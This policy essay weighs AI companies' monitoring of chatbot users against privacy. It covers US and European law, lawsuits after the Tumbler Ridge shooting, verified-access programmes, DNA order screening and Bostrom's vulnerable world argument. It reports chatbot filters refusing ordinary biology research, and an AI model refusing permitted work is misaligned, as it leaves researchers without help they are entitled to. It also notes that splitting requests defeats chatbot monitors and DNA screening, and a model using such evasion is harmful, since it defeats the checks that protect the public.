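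Writers routinely research murder, terrorism and war. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the NSA disclosures, according to Marthews and Tucker. Members who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, so the share among all writers may be lower. Journalists also worry that a search history could expose a source. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai, raised a similar concern about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and may use AI tools for this.

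Members of some minorities face suspicion for reading that would raise none in other people. Hank Asher's list of possible terrorists after September 2001 treated ethnicity and religion as warning signs. A Muslim student who asks a chatbot to explain jihadist ideology, perhaps to argue with a cousin, has more reason than a non-Muslim classmate to fear that a reviewer will guess wrong. O'Neal (2015), reviewing studies of American surveillance since 2001 for the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that some groups had substantially changed how they worked and lived.

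Companies could measure some of this unevenness without collecting new data. They could give reviewers the same flagged conversation under different names, or with and without a mention of the user's religion, and compare how often reviewers escalate each version. For biology, they could compare how often specialists and general reviewers escalate questions from people whose research the company has already confirmed. If general reviewers escalate many more, only specialists should decide those cases.

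## What the law permits, requires and forbids

In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, companies mostly decide for themselves which conversations to review and which users to report. The law lets them monitor widely but requires little monitoring, and its strictest limits apply to the government.

### What a company may read and disclose

The main statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. It restricts what companies can do with their users' communications but has broad exceptions. De Mello Barreto lists those that matter most for AI companies: the user's consent, the ordinary course of business, protection of the provider's own rights and property, and emergencies.

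Companies usually rely on consent, which they say users give by accepting a privacy policy. Critics often question whether that is enough. The emergency exception is firmer but narrower. It lets a provider alert the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. Like OpenAI's "imminent and credible" rule, the exception fits a threatened shooting better than a slow project to develop a pathogen. A company that wanted to report a suspected weapons maker without waiting for a legal demand would therefore probably have to rely on consent.

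Anthropic's privacy policy goes beyond the emergency exception by also allowing disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 uses the narrower test of danger to a person's life or body, and lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could still have alerted the police to an emergency without being asked.

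It is also uncertain how well ECPA, a 1986 statute, fits chatbots. Anthropic runs Claude, so it could argue that it is a party to users' conversations with Claude, and a party can generally disclose what it was told. If courts agreed, ECPA would give chatbot users less protection than email users.

### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have treated surveillance as a search if it violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and a search usually requires a warrant. The Supreme Court later made a large exception, the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied it to bank records and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the telephone numbers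 a person dials. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend the NSA's telephone records programme. Taken literally, the doctrine would let police obtain a chat history without a warrant, because the user gave it to OpenAI.

Courts have narrowed the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with others, including companies. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone companies' records of which masts a phone has connected to. The Court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them.

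The Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had no suspect in a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to search for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google handed over anonymous location data, then more data on fewer of the users, and finally identifying information for three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that no search had taken place, because Chatrie had let Google record his movements and the police had looked at only a short period. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected both arguments.

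Chat histories have a good claim to the same protection. The Supreme Court compared Google's location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Before *Chatrie*, De Mello Barreto thought the main weakness in a chatbot user's claim was that people consciously type each question, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. The ruling weakens that objection, because Google's users had to switch the location service on and the Court still refused to treat this as a free choice to share the data.

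The police will probably need a warrant for anyone's chatbot conversations, although the Supreme Court has not decided this. The government has one decent argument left, which is that chatbot users want the company's system to read their questions, whereas the Court stressed that Google's customers did not want a third party to see or use their locations. But email users also want their provider's system to handle their messages, and the *Warshak* court protected them.

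A warrant might offer little protection if it can cover everyone who asked about a subject. Police could order OpenAI to name every user who asked about a certain toxin in a certain month, much as they ordered Google to name the phones near a credit union. Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that the justices, who divided 6–3, left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. His lawyers had argued that it was not specific enough, and that police could use the same method to find out who had attended a church or a political rally. Whether such warrants are valid will matter more for AI users than the ruling itself, because a search for everyone who asked a question would mostly identify innocent people.

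### Why a company's own search is different

None of these rulings limits OpenAI's own scanning, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. If a company searches its users' messages on its own initiative and passes on what it finds, the police can generally use it. But a court can treat the company as an agent of the government if officials encouraged or took part in the search enough.

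The American statute 18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it. The reporting duty depends on this distinction. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers remain free not to search.

A statute that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of weapons work would be easier to challenge than the scanning OpenAI already does voluntarily, even if the software read the same text. If a court found the compulsory scanning unlawful, prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence, which could make weapons makers harder to convict.

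The legal effect of government pressure is harder to judge when no statute is involved. Canada's AI minister asked Sam Altman in March to reconsider a year of flagged messages. If an American official made a similar request, a defendant exposed by the review could argue that OpenAI had searched on the government's behalf.

Whether police need a warrant can also depend on whether a person at the company has seen the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the same appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where *Wilson* applies, a company that promises customers that only software reads their text may also limit what police can do with its referrals without a warrant.

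### A proposal to copy the rules for banks and child abuse

In a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Law & AI, De Mello Barreto argues that voluntary monitoring is weak because nobody warns the second company when a banned user moves to a competitor. The proposed duty, modelled on § 2258A, to report catastrophic misuse to a central body would let companies warn one another. California's SB 1047 included a similar duty for developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed the bill.

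A company that has to report only what it finds can avoid the duty by not looking. De Mello Barreto acknowledges this and gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but cannot detect them on WhatsApp, where it encrypts the messages. AI companies could likewise move their models onto users' devices, or develop encryption that lets a model work on text its provider cannot read.

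Arrangements that companies introduced in 2026 raise the same problem. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic cannot read the flagged text, so it would have little to report. The law could instead put the duty to report on the customer who holds the conversation, but that customer might be the offender.

The incentive not to look is easy to exaggerate. Online services send millions of reports of abuse material a year without a legal duty to search for it, and AI companies have reasons not to help a terrorist. The incentive is probably strongest for small companies that find monitoring expensive and for those whose customers will pay for privacy.

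The proposal's second model is the Bank Secrecy Act, whose record-keeping rules the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records, and partly because the records covered particular kinds of transaction and had a clear use in law enforcement. De Mello Barreto would keep those limits and add others:

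- Software would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to get help building a biological weapon.
- Companies could not send the government conversations in bulk if nothing had flagged them.
- Companies would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Independent boards would check that monitoring did not spread to other subjects.
- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

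The first safeguard creates a legal problem if the law makes scanning compulsory. Courts have upheld the duty to report abuse images because companies are free not to search for them, and mandatory scanning would remove that freedom. De Mello Barreto accepts that courts may find blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect.

Courts allow some searches without suspicion, such as airport screening, when their purpose goes beyond ordinary crime-fighting. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks that looked for drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly permit a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The proposal's ban on using the data against lesser crimes would therefore help it in court as well as protect users. But scanning every chat for signs of a weapon would be permanent, unlike a roadblock set up in response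 to a specific threat.

A more modest law could require companies to publish which catastrophic risks they search for and how often their detectors miss test cases. This would expose companies that choose not to search, without requiring them to do so. The law could also require a specialist to confirm each concern before a company reports anyone, so that AI companies don't over-report to protect themselves, as banks do.

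### Whether an AI company has a duty to warn

American law does not generally make people responsible for preventing someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a Berkeley student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against victims they can reasonably identify.

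Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, asked a federal court in California to extend this duty to OpenAI, arguing in a 29 October filing that ChatGPT had acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither the company, nor Altman, nor ChatGPT was a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, McIntyre reports. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT was a dynamic online service rather than a tangible product, which would defeat claims that it was defective, and that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

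The messages did not mention the school. This is a strong defence against a duty to warn victims, because OpenAI had no way of knowing whom to warn. It is a weaker defence against a duty to call the police, who could have acted on the shooter's name alone. Stacey's comparison with a therapist is more convincing for OpenAI's reviewers than for ChatGPT, because a therapist's duty is triggered by recognising a credible threat and, according to the lawsuits, two of the reviewers recognised one.

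In September, people who were present at the school filed thirty more complaints, which allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the safety team's recommendation. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the original decision. If the plaintiffs prove that the safety team was overruled, OpenAI will find it harder to present the decision as a careful judgment about danger.

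The wording of any new duty would strongly affect how much companies monitor. A company liable only for threats its staff had recognised could reduce its risk by employing fewer reviewers, a weakness shared by a duty to report. If it were liable for threats it should have recognised, as therapists can be, it would have reason to read far more conversations. A narrower rule could apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded in writing that a user poses a serious danger to others. It would need a separate requirement to review serious flags, to stop companies from dismissing their reviewers.

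OpenAI claims that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. This is a plausible defence against the accusation that ChatGPT gave the shooter harmful advice, since courts have often protected books and games against similar claims. But it does little to answer the accusation that OpenAI's staff should have called the police, because calling them would not have restricted what ChatGPT could say.

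Judges have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage boy who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Dinçer (2025), who works for a group that helped bring the case, explains in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that the judge tied users' right to receive speech to a speaker who intends to express something, and found no such intention in the software. The judge also treated the chatbot as a product. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, takes the opposite view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calling the judge's analysis "cursory" and saying the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind the court in California.

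OpenAI is also fighting lawsuits in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI has asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to be heard in British Columbia instead of California, and the judge was due to consider the request on 17 December. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California.

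State attorneys general have taken an approach that does not depend on a duty to warn. On 14 October 2026, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The harms they cite include ChatGPT assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide.

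The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. If a company responded to the first charge by recording more of what teenagers write, it would make the second worse. It could answer both by changing how the model responds and keeping less data.

### European limits on general monitoring

European law is stricter with companies themselves. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data and must not collect more data, or keep it longer, than its purpose requires. Special rules protect information about health, religion and political opinions, which people often reveal in chats. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, so an automatic referral to the police would be hard to defend. But its preamble recognises a company's legitimate interest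 in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible". It is unsettled how far these rules cover private conversations with a chatbot. Where they apply, they create the same incentive not to look as § 2258A does.

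European courts have also limited what data governments can make companies keep. A 2006 directive required telecommunications companies to store records of everyone's calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), largely because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. The judges applied a proportionality test, under which a measure must serve a serious aim, be effective, be the least intrusive effective option, and do more good than harm.

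The same court made an exception in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A government can order general retention of these records when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. A specific warning of a biological attack might justify such an order. The possibility that someone could use AI to make a pathogen would be a much weaker basis, because it would never end.

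### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canada has proposed a general retention rule of its own in Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which concerns what the police and intelligence agencies can obtain from companies. It is separate from Bill C-34, on chatbots and social media. Mondaq's *Bill C‑22* reports that the government introduced the bill on 12 March 2026 after an earlier version met strong opposition. Without a judge's approval, officers could ask a telecommunications company only whether it serves a particular person, and they would need a court order to get a customer's identifying details. Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, objects that the order would rest on the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law and could apply to any business that serves the public, even a daycare.

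The second part of Canada's lawful-access bill would let the government make electronic service providers store metadata (records about communications, not their content) and build ways to deliver data to the authorities. MPs cut the maximum storage period from a year to six months before passing the bill in June, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. In AFP's *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*, a government spokesman says Canada is the only G7 member without lawful-access legislation. Officials cite extortion threats sent through WhatsApp.

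Senators tried to limit retention to data that companies already collect. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that officials said this would undermine one of the bill's key goals, although the earlier version had no retention requirement. Geist would remove the requirement or cap it at 30 days. The bill may well cover chatbot companies, and six months of connection records could help the police link several accounts to one person. But the police would first have to know whom to ask about. In June 2025 they did not know that OpenAI had banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, and a retention rule would not have changed that.

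Messaging companies fear that the Canadian bill would weaken encryption. Supporters answered in the Senate that its decryption clause follows a 1994 American wiretapping law. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, points out that the American law covers telecommunications carriers but excludes messaging services, which the Canadian bill would include. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its product. Senators rejected an explicit safeguard for encryption by 49 votes to 13.

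The Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with amendments. One, which the government opposed, would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate, which would bring the bill closer to the European test. Another would require annual figures on how often the authorities demand customer information. The next day the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, rejected the annual figures but accepted a ban on forcing companies to install government surveillance tools in their systems, according to HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22*. MPs were due to consider his response the following week. If the Senate gives way, the bill could become law before Parliament's holiday break.

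## Checking identities and materials instead of everyone's questions

Under a proportionality test like the one European courts apply, a government must ask whether something less intrusive than monitoring everyone would work as well. AI companies already check the identity of people who want their models' riskiest help, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are and what they order. Both checks mostly burden people who ask for something unusual.

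### Verified access in biology

Verified access gives most users a limited service and reserves fuller help for those who prove who they are, where they work and why they need it. Anthropic has done this on a small scale since at least May 2025, when it exempted some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand. Its approved users now get Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of Claude Fable.

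Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company first released Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous and beneficial work can look identical. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. By August Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Fable 5.2 cut them by roughly another 40% from Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still blocks most biology research, but a less capable model, Opus 5, answers those requests instead, so the user gets weaker help and Anthropic does not need to know who they are.

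OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for fuller help. An organisation must apply through someone authorised to sign for it and show that its research purpose fits its mission. If approved, it can use the models only for the work in its application, such as vaccine development or supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks it to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dangerous insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover the costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party sues.

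In return, the models give more detailed answers about dual-use work, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. They still refuse to help with weaponization, and OpenAI continues to monitor these customers closely. Approval therefore changes only the answers to the middle grade of requests, such as those about modifying a pathogen.

OpenAI has a separate application process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for the life sciences. Academic laboratories at American universities and businesses with the right kind of contract can apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, though the company promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* to add more, including foreign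 partners. Google DeepMind is working with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab and plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini models, Hindustan Times reports.

### Three levels of access for security work

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity is further along, and it admits some people without an institution. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and is open to individual researchers with a record of reporting software flaws. The middle tier adds authorised simulated attacks and excludes individuals. Anthropic reserves the highest tier for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and reviews those applicants together with the US government.

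What a user can do depends heavily on their tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

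These figures suggest that the lowest tier would be of little use to an attacker who got in with a false record, so Anthropic can be fairly generous in granting it. The same design could work in biology, where a company might accept an individual's publications as proof for moderately sensitive questions and require proof from an institution only for the most dangerous ones.

### Marking users without naming them

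Safety identifiers let a model's developer tell apart the people who use it through another company's app. OpenAI's *Safety checks* advises app makers to create each one by hashing an email address or internal username, which turns it into a string of characters that nobody can convert back. OpenAI can then recognise the same user without receiving their name.

Hashing protects less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the app maker mixed in a secret number first. Still, it is better than handing over names, because an investigator would need some reason to look for a particular person.

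OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them. App makers still have a strong reason to use them. If OpenAI's systems repeatedly flag an organisation's traffic as high-risk, and this continues after a warning, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. Anthropic and Meta accept similar codes, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from Vercel, a company that routes requests to several AI providers.

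OpenAI blocks an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. The app maker could presumably give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but a dangerous user could also get one by opening another account, and OpenAI leaves it to app makers to prevent this. The identifiers therefore work best in products whose makers already know who the users are, such as a hospital's internal software, where dangerous strangers are least likely to be.

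### Researchers who cannot apply

Scientists on OpenAI's forum have complained that they do ordinary research and have no way to get verified. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan writes that the university has no budget for OpenAI accounts, so researchers pay for their own. ChatGPT refused to say whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus multiplies in them. Another user, who mentions scientists in Brazil, warns that the rules will widen the existing gap in equipment and reagents. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab complains that even debugging code or summarising papers sets off the filter.

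A few forum posts cannot show how common this is, and people whose work goes smoothly have little reason to post. The blocks fall mostly on people in a few fields, so they can seriously affect those people even though GPT-6 Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless requests in SecureBio's test. An immunology student in the United States says the restrictions affect half of their work.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose requests are mistakenly blocked to narrow the request, leave out unnecessary procedural detail, and contact the support team if harmless requests keep failing. This is reasonable advice for someone with one awkward question, but it does not help a virologist whose whole job is a sensitive subject. The virologist in Taiwan reported never reaching a human at the help centre.

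The immunology student proposes vetting individuals every year through a background check, proof of training, a search for published papers and a questionnaire. OpenAI could run a similar check fairly cheaply. The student concedes that background checks would be harder for people outside the United States, who already have the least access. Searching for published papers would also favour established scientists over students.

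A better argument for requiring an institution than the companies usually give is that an employer can notice when a colleague behaves strangely, lock a laboratory and answer a company's questions. Credentials only show that someone is a biologist, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was a biologist with a good reason to handle anthrax. But the Taiwanese virologist also has an employer. A university could vouch for its staff by letter without buying accounts for them or promising to pay OpenAI's legal costs, which no doctoral student has the authority to promise.

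Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists is a partial model for this. The company verifies a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, who then adds the rest of the laboratory. Anthropic still limits biologists on that plan to its weaker Opus models. If it let the same investigators vouch for their staff's biology work, many of the people now excluded could get access.

### Whether identity checks reduce surveillance

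Verified access could let a company monitor most people less. If an unverified user cannot get dangerous help in biology, the company has less need to keep a history of that user's biology questions. Blocking the answer would be enough, unless someone keeps trying to get around the filter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far added identity checks without giving up monitoring. They still scan unverified users, and they monitor verified ones as well. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires customers to accept data retention, with exceptions for those approved for zero data retention. Identity checks have therefore added a record of who works on sensitive subjects, and a scientist who has proved that their work is legitimate may end up with a fuller file than an anonymous user.

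A register of people approved to ask about pathogens could do harm. A thief could use it to choose which laboratories' passwords to steal. A government could demand it and learn who studies a disease it finds embarrassing. American laboratories already register their possession of the most dangerous pathogens with the authorities, but this register would record what people study.

Much of the harm is avoidable, because the AI company does not need to hold researchers' names. A university could check its own researchers and give each one a digital credential that proves the holder is an approved biologist and carries a stable code in place of a name. The company would see the code, as it does with a safety identifier, and could block it. The university would reveal the name only if specialists confirmed a serious alarm or a court ordered it to. This requires no exotic technology, but universities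 would have to be willing to do the work, and companies would have to accept not knowing exactly who their customers are.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Someone who learns how to make a virus still needs its genetic material. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. In 2018, a Canadian team doing vaccine research reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail.

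A DNA order is a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. In sequence screening, software cuts the string into short overlapping stretches and compares each with databases of known organisms. It usually also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because many different strings can encode the same protein. If a stretch matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin more closely than anything harmless, the software flags the order and a biologist reviews it. Some flags are mistakes because many dangerous viruses share genes with harmless relatives.

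Suppliers also screen customers. They check that the buyer exists, that the address belongs to a laboratory and that the buyer is not under any government's sanctions. For a flagged order, they may ask about the intended use and whether a safety committee has approved the work. A researcher at a vaccine institute can usually answer within a day, but someone ordering the same gene to a flat would have trouble answering.

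These checks can miss quite a lot. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who wants AI companies to block more biology, helped test them with the FBI's knowledge. His group ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguising them with simple tricks such as splitting them up, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. Toxins redesigned with AI can also be hard to detect, because they may keep their effect while their sequences no longer resemble the originals. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

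Splitting an order among suppliers defeats screening, just as splitting questions among chatbots defeats a monitor, because each one receives only a harmless-looking piece. Suppliers could tell one another which customers they have flagged, but they are competitors, and their customers' orders are often trade secrets.

### Screening an order without reading it

Drug companies do not want an outside screening service to see their unreleased designs, and the service does not want to publish its list of dangerous sequences because the list could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a nonprofit that Esvelt helped to found, uses cryptography to let the two sides compare their sequences without showing them to each other.

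The supplier's computer converts one short stretch of the order, x, into a number h(x), raises it to a random secret power r, and sends h(x)^r to the screening service. This looks like a random number to the service, which raises it to its own secret power k and returns h(x)^(rk). The supplier's computer then raises that to the power 1/r, which cancels r and leaves h(x)^k. The calculations use a number system in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is practically impossible.

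The service has already computed the code h(y)^k for every dangerous stretch y on its list. If a code from the order matches one of these, the order contains a dangerous stretch. If none match, the service can tell only roughly how long the order was. Several servers each hold part of k, so no single server can test guesses about what a customer bought.

Codes match only when two stretches are identical, so a small change to a gene would get past a simple list. SecureDNA therefore adds predicted variants that might still work, but this makes the list long, and its reliability depends on the predictions. The company that makes the DNA also still has to see the order. The method would protect privacy most in "benchtop" machines, which let a laboratory make DNA in its own building. Without a check inside the machine, nobody outside would know what the laboratory made, and this method would tell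 outsiders only about matches.

A chatbot company cannot easily copy the method. Checking a stretch of DNA against a list gives a definite answer, but the danger of a question depends on its meaning and on the rest of the conversation.

### What governments require

American law leaves screening voluntary for most buyers and sellers. In 2024 the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened both orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The rules never covered private buyers without federal grants, who are the main concern. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers.

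Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check customers and to screen orders as short as 50 letters. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers and to report suspicious ones. The act cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

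The patchwork matters because DNA can be sent by post. A supplier that screens carefully loses time, and loses some customers to suppliers that don't. A person refused by one company can try another, possibly abroad. Voluntary screening therefore works worst against buyers who have already been refused, and they are among the buyers who most deserve attention.

Rules on explosives show that governments can check buyers and materials. A 2019 EU regulation doesn't require anyone to monitor what people read about bombs, but it does require shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours. Members of the public also need a licence to buy some of the strongest of these chemicals, if their country allows such sales.

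### Purchases and questions as evidence

A purchase usually reveals more about intent than a question does. Questions about dangerous viruses are free to ask, and novelists, worried parents and students all ask them. An order for part of a dangerous virus costs money, requires a delivery address and makes sense only for someone who has somewhere to use it. Almost all the innocent people who place such orders work in laboratories that can vouch for them.

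Suppose that 60 of the 100 planners in the earlier example order a dangerous sequence in a year, and so do 5,000 legitimate laboratories. About 1.2% of these buyers are planners, compared with 0.00001% of chatbot users. If a check of institutions and safety approvals clears 99% of the laboratories and only 10% of the planners, 54 planners and 50 laboratories remain. In the earlier example, reaching similar odds by monitoring chats meant reading the conversations of a million innocent people. These figures are invented, but they show why the starting group matters.

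The main weakness of these checks is that they miss the 40 planners who never place an order. Those planners could grow a pathogen from a natural source, steal one from work, or use a supplier that does not screen. Materials can also lead investigators to suspect the wrong person, as happened with the Buffalo artist Steve Kurtz.

A DNA supplier that screens orders can also stop a customer who planned everything on a private computer, which a chatbot company cannot do. This advantage grows as open-weight models improve, and it seems to me the strongest reason to fix screening before expanding the monitoring of chats.

 

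Cyberattacks need no materials, so there are no orders to screen. The nearest equivalent is to verify users' identities before giving them access to the most capable AI models, which mainly gives defenders time. Verified defenders can find and repair flaws before open-weight models catch up, perhaps six or seven months later, and anyone can use similar tools unobserved.

Checking materials alone is also risky because a DNA order comes late in a project, perhaps after months of study, and if one supplier misses it there may be little time left to notice anything else. People ask an AI questions earlier, but early questions are the hardest to tell apart from other users'. A refused order could give the police a reason to seek a warrant for the buyer's chat history, if the AI company still has it. They would then search a suspect's questions without reading everyone else's.

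## How a rare catastrophe weighs against everyone's privacy

DNA screening and identity checks work only when an attacker needs something that somebody else controls. If a person could cause mass death with ordinary kitchen items, suppliers would notice nothing, and the police might have to watch everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines that possibility and makes the strongest case for universal monitoring, without recommending it.

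### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but Bostrom thinks extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have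 destroyed many cities.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Far fewer might be enough with a biological weapon. If five semi-skilled people could spend a year making an agent that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

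As an argument for monitoring, his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point discover an easy way to cause destruction on this scale.
2. Some people will want to use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Controls on information and materials will not stop all of them.
4. Close monitoring of everybody would.
5. Governments could not build such monitoring in the short time between the discovery and the first attack.
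6. So governments have a reason to build it in advance.

To show what "close monitoring" might mean, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the footage as it arrives and sends suspicious scenes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The officers would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would show whatever people typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's output and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

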